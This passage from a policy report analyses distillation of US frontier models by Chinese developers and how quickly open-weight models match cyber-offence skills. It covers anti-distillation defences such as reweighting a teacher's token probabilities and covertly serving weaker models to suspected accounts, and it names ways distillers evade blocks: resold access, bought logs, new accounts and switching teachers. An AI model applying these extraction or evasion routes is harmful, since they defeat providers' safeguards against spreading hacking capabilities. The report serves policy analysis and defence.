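where p₁ is the original stand-in's probability for the token and p₂ is the worse copy's. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token makes a student more like the worse copy. Leaving aside a setting for randomness, the teacher then chooses its next token with a probability proportional to

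q(v) × exp(λΔ(v))

where q(v) is its normal probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives 60% to "so" and 40% to "then", and λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then". The probabilities change to about 36% and 64%. The same boost would raise a token at 0.1% only to about 0.16%, so the teacher still rarely writes something absurd.

Savani and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student. The teacher still solved about 70% of mathematics problems, but its traces left the student worse than if it had not trained on them. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

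The defence was much less effective when Javaheri and colleagues followed distillation with reinforcement learning. They tested it at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two weaker settings, the students ended up almost as good as a student of the unprotected teacher, and better than one given reinforcement learning without distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher very bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would put providers off, since customers would move to a competitor.

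Accuracy also understates the harm to honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that the method can make a model switch languages mid-reasoning and still reach the right answer. A customer would notice this, and so would a developer screening the answers for data to discard. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a later method that limits how detectable the changes are. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to spot countermeasures.

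The agencies want providers to alter answers only for suspected accounts. Their advisory suggests that providers vary their responses to these accounts, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct answers by different routes or write in an inconsistent style. Providers could also send these accounts' requests to a weaker model without saying so, and alter responses further once they have confirmed malicious distillation. The advisory also suggests differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to outputs so that they reveal less about the model, though strong noise makes the answers less accurate.

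This limits the harm to honest customers, but a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects and silently moves to a weaker model fares worse than one it bans, because a banned customer knows to go elsewhere. A hospital's security team that unknowingly uses a weaker model may believe its code has passed a thorough review. Outside testers could be misled in the same way, so the agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and evaluators when they change a model's answers.

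No provider has published measurements of how well these tactics work, but earlier experiments suggest their effect will be modest. The OpenThoughts student models learned despite some wrong answers in their training data, and a developer that runs tests on collected patches will discard any broken code. A weaker teacher may not hurt distillers much either, since open research groups have struggled to get better students from stronger teachers.

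### Blocking hacking requests

A provider can block dangerous hacking requests with less disruption to customers, because most never make them. Javaheri and colleagues consider this defence sensible, though they are sceptical of the others that act on single answers. They cite Z.ai's failed attempt to use Claude Fable 5 for such requests.

But according to Anthropic, Z.ai also used another US company's model for its hacking exercises, so developers blocked by one company can switch to another. Every provider with a capable model would have to block finished exploits to keep them out of student models' training data, and providers of open-weight models can't do this.

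Limits on API access hinder defenders, because a security tester who wants to prove that a flaw is serious asks for the same exploit that an attacker would. Providers can make exceptions for people they have vetted, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing. Vetting has to be strict because people have used fraudulent accounts in security research programmes, but strict vetting favours large organisations over independent researchers and small companies.

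Project Glasswing is also the best available test of how much time such a policy gains. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, the strongest teacher model, yet GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits within the usual lag. Perhaps the lag would have been shorter if anyone could have bought access to Mythos Preview.

### What gets through

People can get around the limits by using resold access, which the agencies say passes through "transfer stations", or by buying logs of other people's conversations. These are the two main ways. Tom's Hardware points out that the logs are much harder to stop because the original users may be legitimate customers. Anthropic locks hidden reasoning, which makes these logs less valuable, but the visible answers, code and summaries remain readable.

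How much leakage matters depends on how much data a developer needs. If it can send r requests a day and the provider blocks a share b of them, collecting N exchanges takes

T = N / [r × (1 − b)]

Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day between May and July. The table shows how long it would take to collect three kinds of training set at that rate, if a coding session consists of 30 exchanges:

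| Training set | Exchanges | Nothing blocked | 90% blocked | 99% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 coding sessions | 150,000 | under a day | 6 days | 2 months |
| 1 million single answers | 1 million | 4 days | 40 days | 13 months |
| 1 million coding sessions | 30 million | 4 months | over 3 years | 33 years |

Blocking 90% of requests would hardly delay a developer that needs a small, well-chosen set of responses, but it would make a very large collection of coding sessions impractical. Long agentic tasks, including attacks on networks, should therefore be the hardest skill to copy at scale. The delay would be shorter if the developer found new accounts, bought logs or switched to another teacher model. Nobody outside the providers knows what share of requests they block.

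### The delays that Reuters reported

The strongest evidence that the limits work is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another person said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which was finding it harder to get data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's.

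These claims rest on one unnamed person for each company, and neither company commented. The sources may have wanted to blame American policy for ordinary engineering trouble. But an insider who says safeguards delayed a model also admits that the company was relying on distillation, which neither company has any interest in confirming.

Engineering trouble is another plausible explanation for Z.ai's delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion in the model behind GLM-5.4, and developers often run into delays when they train a much larger model. Z.ai had also reportedly delayed earlier releases because it lacked chips.

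The new US chip rule is a weaker explanation for the November slip, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing operators 90 days to get licences. The source blamed it for a further delay, from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later. Similarly, Moonshot's expected wait of a year or more between major releases depends on it losing its overseas computing power. Reuters does not estimate the safeguards' effect on either company in months.

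The dates give a rough upper limit on how long safeguards delayed Z.ai. The company first aimed for November and then for the end of the year, so the slip before the chip rule was at most two months, and safeguards caused only part of it. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta models suggests that losing Claude and GPT was enough of a setback to make it change teachers, but it also means that Moonshot still has strong teachers.

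GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, may be a better test. It is an interim release, the kind that Kyle Chan told VOA would suffer first from limits on distillation. If it does about as well against closed models on cyber tests as GLM-5.3 did, the autumn safeguards have probably not hurt Z.ai much. If it does worse, the safeguards are a more likely cause than chips, because Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model.

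### How many months the limits could add

The measured lag of 4 to 7 months already reflects the limits in force during the tests, including regional blocks and providers showing summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, so only newer or stricter limits could lengthen it.

Slower progress in coding would delay every hacking skill that depends on coding. Judging by the GLM-5.5 dates, limits on API access would add between zero and two months to the lag. That estimate could be too low if GLM-5.5 also turns out weaker than Z.ai had planned, because release dates don't measure lost quality. A complete cut-off could add much more, especially if the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but no provider has achieved one.

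Withholding security outputs would delay only the skills that student models can't learn from ordinary coding examples, chiefly the hardest exploit work. Moonshot's own test showed that it corrected most of K3's weakness at exploits in about three months, apparently through its own training. A capable developer would therefore need roughly three months at most to make up for missing examples, and possibly no extra time, because GLM-5.3 learned to build exploits within the usual lag.

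Suppose a closed model first shows a new hacking skill on 1 January 2027. The table gives the range of dates on which an open-weight model would match it:

| Effect of stricter limits | Months added | Earliest match | Latest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 May 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Slower coding | 0 to 2 | 1 May 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Security outputs withheld (hardest exploits only) | 0 to 3 | 1 May 2027 | 1 November 2027 |
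| Both, with the delays overlapping | 0 to 3 | 1 May 2027 | 1 November 2027 |
| Both, one delay after the other | 0 to 5 | 1 May 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

The delays would probably overlap, because developers can train on coding and security tasks in the same run, as Xiaomi did. One delay would follow the other only if a model had to become a much better programmer before it could learn anything from practicing exploits. These ranges are estimates from two companies' release dates and one company's unverified test, so they are useful mainly for comparing the two effects.

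Limits on API access could delay coding gains in open-weight models with each new generation of closed models, as long as the limits hold and developers don't find equally good teacher models. Withholding security outputs delays each skill only once, because developers can copy the skill from the first open-weight model that learns it.

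## United States proposals to restrict distillation, and China's response

When a provider catches a developer distilling its models, the developer loses some accounts but can open more. US officials and members of Congress want harsher consequences. By early December 2026, the White House had issued a memorandum, a House committee had approved a bill, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions. None of these steps imposes a penalty by itself. The Commerce Department has also issued a legally binding rule, but it restricts access to chips, not models.

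### What existing law covers

Distillation itself is legal, as The Straits Times notes. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission for such use. A customer who ignores these terms breaches a contract, so the provider can close the account and sue for damages. Neither remedy is very effective against a company in China that signed up under false names. A developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms at all.

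A copyright claim over distillation would face two problems. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and a model's answer usually has none. AI companies also argue that training on other people's writing is fair use. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese critique of US policy, cites a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use but allowed claims over pirated copies to proceed, and Anthropic later agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that training on its own outputs is theft, though it could reply that courts are less tolerant of copying that produces a direct competitor.

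Trade-secret law is more promising for the providers. It prohibits using "improper means" to acquire information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Ordinary answers aren't secret, because the provider sells them to anyone who pays. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection because providers encrypt it, and a developer that extracts it through fake accounts is arguably using misrepresentation.

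The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not broken the law, because he was allowed to use the database. By that reasoning, a paying customer who trains a model on the answers from a provider's model probably doesn't break the law either. Someone who keeps opening fraudulent accounts after the provider has banned them has a weaker defence.

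US law therefore applies more clearly to the fraud than to the training. When Fudan University published its critique in May, there was still no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, and CyberScoop calls ownership of the data in AI systems "fraught". A House committee on China nevertheless recommended in April referring distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

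### Antitrust doubts about sharing information

Providers could detect distillation faster if they shared information about it, because a developer that one company bans can turn to another. But antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have coordinated somewhat through the Frontier Model Forum, but have held back because they are unsure what information they may legally share.

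A court would probably judge such exchanges under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against any harm to competition. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges, such as sharing the signs of a fraudulent account network, would pass. But each exchange needs its own legal analysis, and cautious company lawyers slow the sharing.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed a similar protection the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked the two agencies for equivalent guidance on distillation.

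Such guidance could affect the cyber lag fairly quickly, because it would need no investigation or new law. It would also make it harder for a developer to take work that one company blocks to another company's model, as Z.ai allegedly did. But three dominant companies could also use a shared list of suspects to shut out legitimate rivals.

### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent the memorandum known as NSTM-4 to the heads of government departments on 23 April. It took effect immediately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, and made four commitments:

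- to tell US AI companies who is distilling their models and how;
- to help companies coordinate their defences;
- to develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping distillation;
- to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable.

The memorandum creates no offence and gives companies no new duties. It names no Chinese developer (Defense One, 2026), but the next day the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gave companies much of the information and advice that Kratsios had promised.

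Kratsios described the harm more modestly than the advisory did. He wrote, as quoted by Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but let foreign companies release products that do comparably well on some benchmarks at a much lower cost. That is mainly a commercial complaint. His security complaint is that distillation lets developers strip out safeguards. This affects which requests a model refuses, but has little bearing on how soon an open-weight model can build exploits.

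Two later measures take a similar approach. In June, President Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, as part of a wider order on adopting AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In October, members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one sponsor stressed how expensive it is for American companies to stay ahead.

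These measures can lengthen the cyber lag only by making the providers' own defences work better. Those defences have probably added no more than a couple of months so far, so government advice is likely to add little.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. The bill targets "model extraction attacks", which are unauthorised attempts to extract a closed model's capabilities in order to train or improve another model. An attempt qualifies if it involves getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms of use that forbid training on the outputs. Agencies may infer that purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, or from how well their timing matches the development of another model.

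The bill would require the following:

| Deadline after enactment | Who acts | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Secretary of State | Assess which foreign entities have carried out such attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts for them |
| 210 days | Secretary of Commerce | Report to Congress and publish best practices for defence |
| 210 days | The committee that decides on additions to the Entity List | Vote on whether to add offenders and their majority-owned affiliates |
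| None | Secretary of State | Keep a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" |
| None | President | May freeze offenders' property in the US and ban dealings with them |

The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to a company on it, and the department normally refuses to grant one.

Under the definition, even a small breach of a provider's terms counts as an attack, and any foreign person who carries out an attack is an "entity of concern". The Shanghai researchers who trained a Qwen model on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 could qualify if they broke OpenAI's terms. A university group in Europe that did the same could also qualify, but an American company could not. Providers would also gain some influence over who faces sanctions, since they write the terms.

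The definition has two gaps that matter for the cyber lag. It protects only closed models, so developers could still distill GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, even if those models had been trained on Claude's outputs. It also focuses on querying a model, so it may not cover a developer that buys transcripts of other people's conversations with one, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

The bill's timetable is also flawed, because the vote on the Entity List covers only attackers identified after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the committee holding that vote would have 30 days of new findings to consider, and companies already identified would be left out unless officials caught them again. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it and may have fixed this.

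Even without that flaw, the process is slow. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due on 30 June and the vote by 30 July. If a closed model were released that same 1 January, an open-weight model would be expected to match it between May and August. The first penalties would therefore come at about the time an open-weight model caught up. They could still affect later models, and the threat of penalties might deter developers earlier.

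The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Another tracker, Policy Soup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still showed it at the committee stage in August. Just Security had suggested in April that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. But the provisions that lawmakers were circulating for the defence bill in late November concerned chips, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) did not list H.R. 8283 among them. If H.R. 8283 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the unanimous committee vote suggests that the proposal could still survive.

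### What supporters expect from the bill

Huizenga links the bill to hacking, saying that "American AI models are demonstrating transformative cyber capabilities" and that he wants to stop China from stealing them (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the bill would give the US more time to develop its models safely. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that the bill would close a loophole in chip controls, because Chinese developers can distil American models instead of training their own.

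Just Security makes the most developed case, arguing that private defences can't change the incentives of developers who gain a lot from distillation and lose little when caught. It also defends making sanctions optional, because a president required to impose them could not offer to hold off in return for a developer abandoning its fraudulent accounts.

These arguments depend on how much distillation helps. Just Security acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company, and hopes the bill's assessment would show this. That information may be the bill's most useful contribution to the dispute over L₀, the lag without distillation. However, the bill calls for the economic and national-security consequences of attacks, not an estimate of how much development time they save.

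### The threat of sanctions

The executive branch can add companies to the Entity List without a new law. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a panel of agencies had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. On 23 July, a day after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that where covert distillation amounted to IP theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

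The threat had apparently not been carried out by 15 November, when Hansen was still calling for such listings. On 23 November the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six others. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the reason was suspected diversion of chips to China, not distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had predicted in April that Trump might not want to upset President Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing.

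Listing a Chinese developer would affect the lag mainly by reducing its access to chips. US rules already limit which chips these companies can buy, but still allow some sales. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip model. A listing would make such approvals much harder to obtain.

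Blocking sanctions, which freeze property and ban all dealings, would go further. If imposed after a model's release, they could take it away from defenders without delaying attackers. Many American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and Just Security warns that blocking sanctions would raise hard legal questions for them. A bank that uses GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own code might have to stop, while criminals who had already downloaded the model would keep using it.

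### The rule on overseas computing power

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on remote access to chips on 19 November, effective the same day. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but renting time on them in other countries appeared to be legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet this demand. BIS now claims that such renting has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved.

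Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can also need authorisation if their use changes. The rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

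BIS decides on licences case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA. The public can comment until 19 January, and BIS may still revise the rule. The rule also formally abolishes an earlier, never-enforced control on exporting the weights of some advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

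A rough calculation shows which kinds of training the limit would hinder. DeepSeek priced its own training at $2 per chip-hour, which gives these times for 750 chips:

| Training run | Reported cost | Chip-hours | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1's reasoning training | $294,000 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Reinforcement learning for Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 model | $2.6 million | 1.3 million | 10 weeks |
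| DeepSeek-V3's final training run | $5.6 million | 2.8 million | 5 months |

The times are only approximate, because the developers used different chips and Xiaomi may have paid a different price, but they suggest that a developer could fine-tune a model on a teacher's outputs, and do a fair amount of reinforcement learning, without exceeding the limit. General training of a model as large as Kimi K3 would need far more.

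The rule could lengthen the lag by making major releases less frequent. If a developer releases a flagship every R months, and closed models reach new levels of hacking skill at random times in between, the average wait for a match is R/2, even if the developer's next model is always good enough. If losing overseas computing power doubled Moonshot's interval from six months to a year, the average wait would rise from three months to six. The lag would grow by less than three months, because it depends on whichever open-weight developer catches up first. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been adapting to Huawei's chips, and interim releases also help close the gap.

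This measure seems the most likely of the American ones to lengthen the cyber lag, although BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies getting round chip restrictions, not as a response to distillation. The rule limits how much Chinese developers can train their models on hacking tasks, but gives them a stronger reason to distil. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but the switch to Chinese chips could eventually make Chinese developers harder to hold back.

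### Double standards, open models and research

Chinese critics see the American measures as protecting expensive companies from cheaper rivals. Fudan University argues that American developers want the government to step in because their huge spending on models turns from an advantage into a liability when a competitor can acquire similar skills cheaply. It also notes that academics at Stanford and Berkeley used data from OpenAI's GPT models to build the well-known models Alpaca and Vicuna without being accused of theft.

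Fudan University's other example of a double standard is weaker. The company behind Cursor did not admit that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi K2.5 until outside developers noticed. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, which Anthropic has not done with Claude. The charge fits H.R. 8283 better, because the bill would punish foreign developers for conduct that it does not punish in American ones.

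The bill expressly exempts training that a provider allows, and calls it a legitimate research method, but this protects researchers only as far as the providers' terms do. An academic who wants to study how skills pass between models, as several of the experiments on refusals did, would need to check whether the work counts as building a competitor. Limiting the bill to distillation above a minimum scale, or to cases involving fraud, would reduce this risk while still covering the campaigns that Anthropic described.

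The restrictions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers had ties to a listed developer, and industry groups have already objected. China's commerce ministry cites nearly 200 American start-ups that urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

### China's denial and the Chengdu talks

China's commerce ministry answered the accusations in a July statement, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* translates in full. The ministry said the American claims lacked evidence and legal backing. It argued that the interval between American and Chinese releases was too short for Chinese companies to have relied on distillation. It also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, and promised to take all necessary measures against any action harming China's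 interests.

The argument about release dates somewhat weakens the claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. It is a weaker argument against claims of distillation in general, because a developer can keep collecting outputs from each new model while training its own. The ministry rejected the accusation that Chinese companies rely on distillation but described the practice as common, so its statement doesn't quite deny that they distil.

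Chinese officials were more flexible in private. The Straits Times reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting where theft had occurred. A US official said the Chinese side made no concrete commitments.

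Beijing has its own reasons to be cautious about restricting distillation. In January eight government agencies issued a manufacturing policy that supports using distillation to put small, cheap models into factories, though it includes no instruction to distil American models. Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one person familiar with the discussions. A clear answer could change their behaviour more than an American blacklist, but it would probably make the lag less dependent on distillation only if the regulator enforced it.

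### China's limits on its own models

China is also considering controls on what its developers release abroad. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials judge "world-leading". That month, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

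Some developers have already become more cautious:

- Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.
- Moonshot filtered security material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August.
- Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

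Z.ai's warnings give some defenders a head start but don't delay the model's cyber skills. Filtering delays those skills only if it works, and Moonshot's own test suggests that it reduced K3.1 Pro's only a little. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk.

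Withholding weights works more reliably, because Alibaba keeps control of its flagship. But keeping the flagship closed also brings Alibaba paying customers, and the company had kept strong models closed before the draft ban appeared. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the proposal changed Alibaba's behaviour.

The draft ban could lengthen the cyber lag more than any of the American proposals if officials treat publishing weights as an export. It would cover skills that models learned through reinforcement learning as well as those copied from Claude. Attackers outside China would then have to wait for a developer elsewhere to publish a comparable model. Defenders outside China would also lose access to the Chinese models, while Chinese state hackers could presumably keep using them. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities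 as strategic assets. If he is right, officials may enforce the ban most strictly on the models that most worry foreign defenders, in order to keep an advantage.
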